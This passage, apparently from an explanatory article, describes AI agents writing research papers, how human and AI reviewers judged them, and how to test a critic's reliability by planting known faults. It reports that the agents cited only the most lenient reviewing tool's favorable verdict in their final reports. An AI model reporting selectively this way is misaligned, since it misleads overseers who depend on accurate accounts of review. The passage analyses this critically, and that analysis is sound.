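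These are good reasons. Anyone can see that a few failed signals don't rule out all the others, and that a word count is a doubtful measure of a model trained on those words, but a reader would need to know the field to make Nguyen's point about the earlier papers. However, the reviewers were not neutral. Both knew that an AI system had written the papers, and both had worked on the same questions. Africa added, in a comment he said he would leave out of a real review, that the agent had missed the point of his own team's paper. That comment gives a reason to prefer his approach, but the circular measurement would be a fault on any approach.

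Each agent could also send its draft to another AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper. These reviewers found many of the same faults. One said that six failed statistics don't establish that no advantage exists, and another asked how a fixed list of words could measure a trait. But they listed the fatal problems among many small ones and usually recommended a "weak reject", a milder verdict than the experts gave.

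The AI reviewer never recommended accepting a draft, but a reviewer that rejected everything would have done the same. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether it was a strong critic or an indiscriminate one, because neither paper was good. Somebody would have to test it on good papers too to learn how informative its approval is.

The agents responded to criticism mostly by adding caveats and claiming less. Africa noticed that their hypotheses became narrower and less interesting over time. When an author amends a claim this way, a reader should count only the amended claim as having survived. If an author retreats from "solvent X is safe" to "two years at 5 parts per million did not harm these rats", the new claim may withstand every further question without helping the factory set a limit.

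Both agents also had a choice of critics. One outside reviewing tool was more lenient than the rest and recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited its recommendation in their final reports. If an author can consult several critics and report only the most favorable review, the effect is much the same as rewriting a faulty argument until it passes. An officer who hears that a report passed review should ask how many reviewers saw it and what the others said.

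### Measuring a critic

The officer can estimate how strongly a critic's approval supports a report by testing the critic on reports whose faults she already knows. She might take 40 reports that she has checked carefully and plant a serious fault in half of them, such as a study of the wrong chemical. If the critic passes 18 of the 20 intact reports and 4 of the 20 altered ones, its approval would raise the probability that a report is sound from 50% to about 82%. But because 20 altered reports is a small sample, the critic might in the long run pass anywhere from about 6% to 44% of such reports.

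Elasky and colleagues recommend a similar check before anyone relies on an AI critic. They suggest testing whether the critic is better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and whether the judge verifies what the critic says. The officer should include herself in the test, since she is the judge. She should also use reports written by the system she intends to rely on, because a critic that catches one author's mistakes may make the same mistakes as another. The test covers only the kinds of fault she thinks to plant.
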